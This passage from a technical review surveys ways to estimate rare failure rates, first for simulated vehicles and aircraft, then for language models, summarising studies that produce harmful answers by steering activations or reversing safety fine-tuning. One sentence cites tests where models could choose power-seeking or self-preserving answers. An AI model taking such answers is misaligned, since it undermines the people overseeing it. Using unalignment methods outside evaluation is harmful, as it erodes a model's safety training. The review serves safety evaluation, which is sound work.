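All of these estimates can be too low if the method misses a way of failing. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with Deep-PrAE, the upper-bound method described earlier. Deep-PrAE learns a region that contains every failure, as long as more extreme inputs are never safer.

The simplest such region includes every input except those that a tested safe case proves safe. Its boundary has many corners, and each can need its own tilt in the proposal. A neural network gives a boundary with far fewer corners. In a later version, Arief and colleagues extend the method beyond normal distributions. They also note that a tester can speed up the calculation by discarding some of the safe cases, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

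The first test problem for Deep-PrAE was two-dimensional, with two ways of failing and failure probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. Such a rate is too small to check by counting failures, so the reference value came from a proposal distribution designed with full knowledge of the failure region. Each test used 30,000 draws.

The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one way of failing. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the relative error calculated from its own draws was usually below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The true value always fell between the upper and lower bounds from Deep-PrAE, even though Deep-PrAE learned the failure region from the same cross-entropy draws that produced the underestimates.

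In the driving test, an automated car followed a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The human driver's acceleration changed at random every four seconds, which gave 15 random inputs, and a run failed if the cars collided. With 10,000 runs, there were no collisions to count in any of the settings tested. Deep-PrAE gave upper and lower bounds on the collision rate. In one setting, its proposal needed 42 tilts, compared with 5,644 for the simplest region.

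The driving test had no independent reference value. Arief and colleagues argue that the basic cross-entropy method and splitting underestimated the failure rate, because two other methods gave higher estimates. The latter two can miss failures but are unlikely to overestimate the rate by much. Their higher estimates are therefore good evidence against the lower ones, but they don't show that the bounds contained the true rate.

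The bounds also depend heavily on the assumption about extreme inputs. Arief and co-workers calculate that, in one setting, 1,000 simulated runs would be enough to check whether the collision rate is below 10⁻⁸. Without the assumption, 1,000 collision-free runs could rule out only rates above 0.3%, which is 300,000 times higher. The method needs so few simulated runs because its second stage calls the learned classifier instead of the simulator. The bound may fail if a more extreme input is safer, for example when a driver's harder initial braking makes the automated car slow down early enough to avoid a later collision.

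Moss and colleagues estimated the rate of missed runways at 0.58% in their runway-detection test. The test also relied on a learned failure region, but had no guarantee that the region contained every failure. In 2023 they reported that their method was already supplementing certification by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

In that application, the detector reports only whether it found the runway, so the method has no score to guide its search. It predicts failures with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the chance of failure at untested inputs and the uncertainty of each estimate. The computation grows with the cube of the number of tests, which is manageable for about a thousand tests but not for millions.

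### From the simulator to the road

Corso, Sinha and Delecki and their co-workers checked their methods by running the same simulators more times. These checks show that the methods estimate the simulated failure rate accurately, but not whether real vehicles or aircraft fail at that rate.

A simulated failure rate can differ from the real one because the model of the disturbances is wrong. Testers usually build this model from recorded data or expert judgement, and rare failures depend on its tails, where testers have the least data. Suppose an aircraft fails when a sensor error exceeds four times its assumed standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, the failure rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times higher. If it is 20% larger, the rate is more than 13 times higher. Such errors in the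 estimated rate would be much larger than the 6% to 18% errors of SPAIS, and more simulated runs wouldn't reveal them.

Sinha and co-workers assume the distribution of disturbances is known, and warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could make people overconfident in a system. They suggest monitoring the deployed system for unfamiliar conditions, or calculating the highest failure rate over a range of plausible disturbance models. They also call on regulators and companies to agree on standard operating conditions for particular tasks.

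A tester who later obtains a better disturbance model can often reuse the old runs. The results stay the same, and the tester recalculates each run's weight using the probability of its disturbances under the new model. This works as long as the proposal distribution produced enough of the failures that contribute most to the failure rate under the new model.

The simulator can also be inaccurate, for instance in how a tyre grips a wet road or how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Reweighting the simulated runs can't correct such an error, because the simulated car may get safely through a situation in which the real one would crash.

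Tests with a physical vehicle can expose some of these errors. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and co-workers put a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic, which the car perceived as real. A neural network decided when the simulated drivers should make dangerous manoeuvres. It trained only on the moments when such a manoeuvre mattered, because these are too rare in ordinary driving to learn from. Feng and co-workers reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The car's own behaviour was real, but the estimated crash rate still depended on the model of how other drivers behave.

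No one has confirmed the simulated failure rates in this section by measuring how often the same systems fail in real use. At a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, measuring the real rate to within 10% would take about five million encounters, including around 100 collisions. Testers can compare more frequent events, such as hard braking, with much less driving, but a simulator that reproduces those events correctly may still be wrong about the rarer conditions that lead to a crash.

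## Rare language-model outputs sampled from an altered model

A vehicle tester has to build a model of sensor noise or traffic, and any error in that model carries over to the estimated failure rate. A language model answering a fixed prompt computes the probability of every token it samples, so the target distribution p is known exactly. The tester still needs a proposal distribution that often produces failing answers.

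One such proposal is an altered copy of the tested model that fails more often. Both models compute a probability for every token, so the importance weight of an answer is the product of its token ratios, each being the tested model's probability divided by the copy's. Suppose a faulty line of code has three tokens, to which the tested model gives probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.8, and the copy 0.2, 0.95 and 0.8. The ratios are 0.005, 0.947 and 1, so the weight is 0.0047, and the copy generates this line about 210 times as often as the tested model. The tested model doesn't have to generate any answers, only compute token probabilities for the copy's answers.

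Language models normally give every token in their vocabulary some probability, so the copy can in principle write any answer. But many applications discard the least likely tokens at each step. If the tester does the same when sampling from the copy, the copy may be unable to produce some failures, and the estimate will then be too low on average. The probabilities in the weight must also reflect the sampling settings used for each model.

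### A copy with adjustable settings

Angell and colleagues shift the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) in a direction associated with unsafe answers. A stronger shift produces harmful answers more often, but those answers differ more from the tested model's own harmful answers, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

*Mixing* keeps the copy close to the tested model by drawing each token from a blend of the two models, with a fraction α from the tested model. No token ratio can then exceed 1/α. The weight for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so with α = 0.1 the limit for a 100-token answer is 10¹⁰⁰. Hesterberg's defensive mixture gives a much stronger guarantee because it chooses between the two distributions once for the whole case, which limits the whole weight to 1/λ.

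*Switching* samples the opening of the answer from the altered model and the rest from the tested model. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. This should work best when the first few words largely determine whether the answer will be harmful.

Angell and colleagues choose all three settings with the cross-entropy method. They generate pilot answers under randomly chosen settings, keep the harmful ones, and weight each by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the random mixture. They then pick the settings φ that minimise

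−(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ) · log q_φ(xᵢ)

where k is the number of pilot answers, w is the weight and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The pilot used 10% of the queries, and each model then kept one choice of settings for all 313.

For each query, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with a count from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two generally agreed for all five models, and they report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

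A 20-fold reduction in draws is well short of what is possible for rare failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, a proposal that failed half the time and gave all failures equal weight would need one ten-thousandth as many draws as counting failures in ordinary samples. If the reduction at that rate is only 20-fold, nearly all the remaining variance comes from uneven weights. On a toxic children's story with a failure rate near 10⁻⁵, Liu and colleagues found the same method less efficient than counting.

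The comparison also can't show how accurate the method is below about 10⁻⁴, because the smallest nonzero reference value is one harmful answer in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded queries with no harmful answers in the count, leaving only about 56 of the 313 for Olmo-3-7B. They estimated a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one of the queries, which is far too low to check by counting.

### Training a copy for one failure

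Adjusting the copy in this way requires examples of the behaviour and a pilot that contains some failures. Yang and colleagues avoid both requirements by training a separate copy for each failure, a method they call Iterative Unalignment. They train each copy to increase a *surrogate*, a score that changes smoothly with the copy's weights and tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely.

The surrogate only guides the training. In the final estimate, a fixed yes-or-no rule determines which outputs count as failures, so a poor surrogate doesn't change what the test measures, but it can make the proposal inefficient. If the surrogate also gives high scores to some safe outputs, some draws are wasted on them, which is usually tolerable. A surrogate that misses some of the failures is more dangerous, because the copy may then produce those failures so rarely that their weights become enormous.

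In each training step, the copy generates a batch of outputs and the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the batch average of

S(y) − λ · R(y)

Here S is the surrogate and R is a penalty for moving away from the tested model. At each position in the output, the algorithm compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token u, and adds

Σ q(u) · log(q(u)/p(u))

to the penalty. The expected total over all positions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the copy from the tested model.

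The chi-square divergence from the variance formula would be the more natural penalty, but estimates of it from a finite batch are unreliable. The divergence used here can be estimated much better because it depends mostly on outputs the copy produces often. The penalty discourages the copy from concentrating on a few failures, but it can't restore a kind of failure that the surrogate misses.

The best λ changes during training. If it is too small, the copy settles on a few failures, and if it is too large, failures stay rare. Yang and colleagues adjust λ using the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of cases when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. After each step, λ changes to

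λ · e^(η(target − observed))

where "observed" is the effective sample size as a share of the batch and η controls the speed of adjustment. The target is 0.5% of the batch until a tenth of the outputs are failures. After that, the algorithm uses only the weights of the failures, with a target of 10%.

If the observed weights were representative, an effective sample size of 10% among the failures would correspond to a chi-square divergence of 9. An altered model that failed 30% of the time would then need about 3,200 draws for a relative error of 10%. But the weights may be unrepresentative even when the effective sample size is high. A batch with 1,000 copies of one failing answer and none of another still has an effective sample size of 1,000.

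### Results on events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters), using 319 harmless or mildly offensive events. Most events required one chosen token to appear within 10, 30 or 50 tokens of generated text. Others required three chosen words, or a score above a threshold from a simple profanity classifier. For the token events, next-token probabilities give accurate reference values, so there is no need to wait for the token to appear.

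The method can make very rare outputs common in the samples. One token had a probability of 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ under GPT-2 Small but appeared in 26% of the trained copy's outputs. Its estimated probability under GPT-2 Small was 1.29 × 10⁻⁸.

The main comparison required 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate, μ. Counting needs about 3/μ outputs to meet this standard, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs, counting needed about 92 million outputs on average and the trained copy about 1,100. Using the trained copy took about 37 minutes of computing on one graphics processor, including training, compared with 24 days for counting.

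That is about a 950-fold gain. The gain was larger for shorter outputs. For events in this range on GPT-2 Small, it stayed above 800-fold even when 95% of estimates had to be within a factor of about three.

For events that required three words, the gains were much smaller, and training often took more compute than it saved. The table shows some results for 10-token outputs from GPT-2 Small at the factor-of-ten standard.

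| Event | Probability | Outputs needed, counting | Outputs needed, trained copy | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words in a set order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three words in any order | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,118 | 384 | 0.2 |
| | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,162 | 640 | 0.6 |
| | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 |

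By these figures, training one copy took about as much compute as generating 68,000 ordinary outputs, so counting takes less compute for any event it can measure with fewer outputs than that. The events that allowed any order were harder because the copy had to produce all six orders in roughly the right proportions.

The method also needed more outputs on the larger model. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 10-token outputs, it needed about 1,400 outputs from the copy of Gemma-2 and about 350 from the copy of GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's vocabulary, which is five times larger, may be one reason.

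The surrogates in these tests were unusually good. For a single token, the surrogate was the average log-probability of that token, which is almost the event itself. When Yang and colleagues used a copy trained on one word to estimate the probability of broader or narrower events, the error grew with the mismatch. For a real failure, such as an agent deleting important data, a tester would first have to find a surrogate that favours all the ways the failure can happen.

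### Following the trend back to the tested model

Importance weights can correct the proportions only of failures that the altered model has produced. A tester can instead measure the failure rate across a series of altered models and extrapolate to the tested one. Pernice and Aranguri proposed one such method, *logit-path extrapolation*, in May 2026. It measures the failure rate at several points on a path between the tested model and a less safe variant, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate.

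Reichherzer and colleagues used a similar line for the code that compares two secret tokens. With 1,024 outputs from each of four altered models, the line's estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly measured rates for Qwen3-8B, both before and after safety fine-tuning. Direct measurement needed about 87 times as many outputs. They say the extrapolation would normally seem reckless because the rate had already deviated from the line at slightly stronger alterations, and they attribute part of the close agreement to luck.

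The path they use applies exponential tilting to every token. If h is the text so far and u a possible next token, then

p_α(u | h) = p₀(u | h) · e^(α·d(u | h)) / Z_α(h)

where d measures how much fine-tuning lowered the token's log-probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The setting α = 0 gives the model before fine-tuning and α = −1 the model after it. Positive values push the model in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning.

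Along this path, the log-odds between any two next tokens change linearly. But the failure rate is a sum of the probabilities of many answers, each a product of many token probabilities, so its logarithm need not change linearly. The measured points also cannot show how the failure rate changes closer to the tested model, where failures are too rare to count.

### The slope from a single batch

Reichherzer and colleagues found that they could calculate the slope of the line from one altered model. Let P(α) be the failure rate at setting α, which is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing answers y. Each answer has a *score*, G(y), which is the rate at which log p_α(y) changes with α. The derivative of p_α(y) is then p_α(y) · G(y), so

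dP/dα = Σ p_α(y) · G(y), summed over the failing answers

Dividing both sides by P gives

d(log P)/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P] · G(y) = E[G(y) | failure]

Each fraction p_α(y)/P is the probability of the answer y given that the model fails, so the slope of the log failure rate is the average score among the failures.

For example, suppose an altered model has two failing answers, A and B, which it writes 8% and 2% of the time. Their scores are 2 and 1. Raising α by 0.01 increases A's probability by about 2% and B's by about 1%, in relative terms. The total goes from 10% to about 10.18%, a relative increase of 1.8%. The average score among failures is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, which gives the same slope.

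The score of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

G(y) = Σ [d(y_t | h_t) − average of d over all possible next tokens]

The average is taken under p_α. Both models have already computed all the necessary probabilities while generating the answer, so the slope requires no further sampling. If a batch at α* has failure rate P̂ and average score ŝ, the estimate for another setting β is

P̂(β) = P̂ · e^((β − α*)ŝ)

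With the same number of labelled outputs, this estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.35 across 32 failure rates on short code tasks, compared with 2.11 for a line through four altered models.

The labelled batch has to come from a point on the path where failures are common enough to average but not so common that the curve has begun to level off. Reichherzer and colleagues look for this point with unlabelled outputs by measuring how far each altered model has diverged from the model at α = 0. If the tilt changed only how often the model fails and not which failures it writes, this divergence would stop growing at −log P(0), which is 13.8 for a failure rate of one in a million. In practice the tilt also changes which failures the model writes, so they use the divergence only to decide where to take the labelled batch.

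### What reweighting and extrapolation assume

The labelled batch also gives an ordinary importance-sampling estimate, in which each failure has the weight p_β(y)/p_α*(y). This estimate is unbiased for a batch of fixed size, whatever the shape of the failure-rate curve. But it is accurate in a single test only if the batch includes the failures that account for most of the failure probability at the target setting.

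Extrapolation doesn't need every important failure to appear in the batch, but it assumes that log P is nearly straight all the way from the batch to the target. The curvature at any point is

Var(G | failure) − E[V | failure]

where V adds up the variance of d over the possible next tokens at each step of the answer. Differences between the failures' scores bend the curve upwards, which makes the extrapolated rate too low. The V term bends the curve downwards, as happens when failures become so common that the rate can't rise much further. An estimate from such a point is too high. The curvature can be estimated where the batch was drawn, but not along the rest of the path.

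In the example with answers A and B, suppose the target is five units below the altered model and both scores stay constant along the path. A's probability falls to 0.08 × e^(−10), or 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, and B's falls to 0.02 × e^(−5), or 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Extrapolation gives 0.1 × e^(−9), or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 11 times too low because most of the failures in the batch were A, whose probability falls faster than B's. Reweighting a batch of 1,000 answers has a relative error of only about 22%, because B appears about 20 times.

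Suppose B has a probability of 10⁻⁴ everywhere on the path. Then 90% of batches of 1,000 answers will not contain B. In those batches, both methods give about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, only 3% of the true rate, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the slope. If the scores of 124 failures have a standard deviation of 1, the slope has a standard error of 0.09. Over a distance of 5.5 units, an error of that size changes the estimated rate by a factor of 1.6. A larger batch would reduce this error but not the error from curvature.

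### Results on 41 targets

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the methods on 41 failure rates of Qwen3-8B across two kinds of code task. For 29 rates the model completed a short expression, and for the other 12 it wrote the body of a function from the CWEval benchmark, which tests whether code both works and is secure. For each rate, they counted at least five failures to get the reference value.

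They also tested reweighting at a setting chosen by Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy criterion, which needs a labelled pilot. The altered models came from a different family, so this does not test Angell and colleagues' full method. In the table, a typical error of 1.36 means that the median estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.36. The spread is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to count typically varies.

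| Method | Typical error, expressions | Spread, expressions | Typical error, functions | Spread, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 |
| Reweighting the same batch | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Reweighting, setting chosen by pilot | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 |

Extrapolation was within a factor of three of the count for 37 of the 41 targets. Reweighting with a pilot was the most accurate method on short expressions, where failures usually take one form. It used about four times as many labelled outputs as extrapolation, but only 12% more outputs in total, because extrapolation also needs an unlabelled search. Extrapolation's saving in labelled outputs therefore matters mainly when labelling is expensive.

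The 41 targets exclude a task on which the altered model failed in 698 of 1,024 outputs. Extrapolation would have overestimated the task's two failure rates by factors of 11 and 71, while reweighting was almost exactly right. Reichherzer and colleagues give no estimate when more than half the outputs fail, but they added this rule after obtaining the reference counts for this task. Including the task's two targets would make the result 37 out of 43.

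How far from the tested model to sample the batch also depends on the method. Moving the batch one unit further away left only 6 of 35 extrapolated estimates within a factor of three, while all 35 reweighted estimates were still within that range at two units further. At three units further, the typical reweighted estimate was wrong by a factor of only 1.33, but one was 283 times too low. In that case, a single answer had supplied 99% of the estimate at two units and did not appear in the batch at three.

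### When the altered model writes the wrong failures

The largest errors occurred on functions that can fail in several ways. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the directly measured rate. The last column shows the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the altered models' failures.

| Task | Direct rate | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Programs in common |
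|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, earlier version | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 | 1.3 | 90% |
| Encryption, later version | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0% |
| File conversion, later version 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File conversion, later version 2 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.04 | 12% |
| Key size, later version | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 | 0.80 | 94% |

The "earlier" and "later" versions are two stages of the same safety fine-tuning. For the later version on the encryption task, the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2% of that rate. The altered model failed in 309 of 1,024 outputs, but none of the programs from the 21 directly counted failures appeared among the altered models' failures.

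Extrapolation looks much better for the later version because two errors nearly cancelled. The same line had overestimated the earlier version's failure rate fivefold, because it predicted a 15-fold fall from the altered model when the actual fall was 77-fold. From the earlier version to the later one, it predicted a 125-fold fall, but the actual fall was about 32-fold.

In the file-conversion task, the model writes a function that reads a YAML file and converts it to another format. The intended failure was to load the file with a command that lets a malicious file run code, and the fine-tuning trained only the choice of loading command. All 13 failures counted directly in the two later versions used the safe command but failed to catch an error when given a malicious file. They failed the security test, but this does not show that an attacker could exploit them.

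Reversing the fine-tuning mainly brings back the unsafe command, so it is poor at finding these remaining failures. This problem may be common after successful safety training, since the failures that survive are likely to be ones the training didn't address.

Both methods can also be wrong at the same time. In the last file-conversion row, extrapolation gave 12% of the true rate and reweighting gave 4%. A tester without a reference value would see that the two estimates were within a factor of three of each other, but not that both were far too low. For the other file-conversion version, the reweighted estimate was 11 times too high because one rare failure happened to appear in the batch with a very large weight.

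### Longer answers and conversations

Most of these tests used short outputs. Yang and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens, and the functions in Reichherzer and colleagues' tests had median lengths of 17 to 91 tokens. A reasoning model or an agent may write thousands of tokens before it fails, and each token sampled from the altered model multiplies the weight by another ratio.

Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their estimator to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, but they tested it only on single questions to models without a reasoning stage. For a reasoning model, the weight must cover the whole chain of reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of the model's turns. The probabilities of the user's messages are the same under both distributions, so they cancel. However, the tester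 needs a simulated user to write those messages, and the failure rate then applies to conversations with that simulated user.

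## Rare inputs and the distribution met in deployment

In use, prompts vary as well as answers, and testers usually know far less about their users' prompts than about a model's token probabilities.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), avoided this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by defining the input distribution themselves. They drew each input token independently at random. One of their eight distributions gives random English words, and another gives strings of hexadecimal digits. The model always picks its most probable next token, and the rare event is that it picks a particular target token.

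The original experiments and Parulekar and Liu's later tests of GA-AMLS both used transformers with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Both obtained reference values by counting how often the model output each target token across 2³² random inputs. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 65,000 model calls, and simple counting with that many calls would almost always find no instances of the target token.

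Two of the methods use importance sampling with a tilted input distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but changes the token probabilities at each position i:

q_i(u) ∝ p_i(u) · e^(s_i(u)/T)

Here s_i(u) estimates, from the model's gradients, how much putting token u at position i would raise the target token's raw score. The number T controls the strength of the tilt. The values of s_i(u) depend on the inputs drawn, so the method alternates between drawing a batch and updating them. It weights each batch using the proposal that produced it, which keeps the probability estimate unbiased. But ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens. If the target is likely only when the last two input tokens match, no set of separate token probabilities will produce matching pairs reliably.

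Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) tilts by the target's raw score M(x) for the whole input:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(M(x)/T)

MHIS samples from this distribution with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time. The normalizing constant is unknown, so Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same draws, as one divided by the average of e^(−M(x)/T). This estimate has the same form as the harmonic mean estimator that Grosse and colleagues criticised, and it makes MHIS not exactly unbiased. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error comes from other steps.

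The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. This doesn't require finding any input that produces the target. The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, treats the gap between the target's raw score and the highest raw score as normally distributed.

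Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the activations just before the model's last step into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every observed first part with every observed second part, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial activations. If both parts contribute equally to an event with probability 10⁻⁸, about 10,000 inputs are enough to detect it, instead of 100 million. If only one part matters, QLD is no better than counting how often the event occurs among the sampled inputs.

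Wu and Hilton scored each estimate μ̂ by the loss

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1

which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. The first row shows the best constant guess, which stands in for counting.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
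| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, with MHIS ahead on the largest model, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. None of the methods was accurate, though. An estimate would have a loss of 1.48 if it were 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

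The losses also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were zero, which would give an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. A tester without those probabilities couldn't fit this curve.

### Why ARC still pursues extrapolation

QLD improved when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, but it levelled off at a higher loss than the importance-sampling methods. More data can't correct its assumption that the two parts are independent. Even so, ARC says in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the same work, that it is more excited about activation extrapolation than about better sampling methods.

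Importance sampling doesn't work when the inputs that cause failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But the hash behaves like a random number, so we can easily estimate the probability of any particular value as about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

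The other reason is that a developer could try to make a failure rarer by training the model to lower the failure's estimated probability. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an estimate based on activations could lower the probability of failures that no search has found. However, it might lower the estimate by exploiting errors in the fitted distribution, without making the failure rarer.

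Wu and Hilton's experiments don't yet support either hope, because importance sampling could find the failing inputs in most of their tests. They also acknowledge that a developer worried about a single output token could block it. Later work has extended extrapolation. GA-AMLS samples in stages from a fitted distribution of activations. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead extrapolate from less safe variants of the model, and report the 30-fold reduction for Qwen 3 4B.

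### Failures that concentrate on a few inputs

Random strings of tokens are unlike anything users write. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems, with blanks for the names and numbers, as more natural inputs. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers built nine templates, each with about 100,000 equally likely versions. They had the model answer each problem several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

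Most failures came from a few input values. On a problem template about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the problem mentioned one cup of water, which the model needlessly converted to 16 teaspoons. On a third template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when the area was 35.

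Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal that draws these values more often. They started training from uniform draws, ran ten rounds, and then mixed in some of the original distribution, as Hesterberg recommended. The table shows the ratio of the number of problems uniform sampling needed to the number the learned proposal needed for an equally narrow confidence interval, with 10% of the original distribution mixed into the proposal.

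| Model and template | Saving with 8 answers per vote | Saving with 16 answers per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, template 0 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, template 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, template 0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, template 7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 2.8 | 156 |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional, and most of the others are below 20-fold. Savings tended to grow with the number of answers per vote, because voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a particular input causes repeatedly. The reported figures are the best across many training and evaluation sample sizes, so a tester who had to choose the sizes in advance would probably save less.

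The failure rates that Kim and colleagues quote range from 0.0254% to 2.59%, at least 25 times the five-nines level of one failure in 100,000. At that level, a first round of 100,000 uniform draws would contain about one failure, leaving little data for fitting the proposal. The method still distinguished between models that all seemed nearly perfect. On template 0 with 16 answers per vote, the failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen.

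When failures are this concentrated, the rate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the fraction 2/7 appeared twice as often in the juggling problem, the failure rate of gpt-oss-20b would rise by about 80% with no change to the model.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

A tester may want to know how dangerous the worst of the many queries that arrive after release will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a much smaller test. For each test query x, they measure r(x), the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if no sampled answer has failed.

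Let Q(n) be the risk that one query in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries gives rough values of Q(100) and Q(1,000), and the tester wants Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues convert each risk to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln r)

and assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Solving for Q(n) gives

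−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

with positive constants C and k that depend on the line.

Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value, and the formula predicts the same ratio for each further tenfold increase in n. So Q(10,000) would be 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, and Q(100,000) would be 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%.

The same line also gives a forecast of the chance that at least one of n queries fails when the model answers each once:

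1 − (1 − r(x₁)) × (1 − r(x₂)) × … × (1 − r(x_n))

Jones and colleagues simulate the risks in this product, taking most of them from the test and the highest from the extended line.

For their main experiments, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested four models. Sampling enough answers to measure every r(x) would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a key word in it, which a model can compute directly. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

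The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest risk 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the risks had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extended line.

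Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* summarises further tests in which models could choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

Angell and colleagues used their weighted-sampling estimates of r(x) in place of the probability of a fixed answer. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is

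1 − F(τ)^n

Angell and colleagues used Grok-3, another language model, to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They then estimated F from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the highest risks in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the task was fairly easy. The second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for sets up to 900 times as large. If Angell and colleagues split the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, most requests also appeared in both sets under different wordings.

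### Training a model to fail predictably

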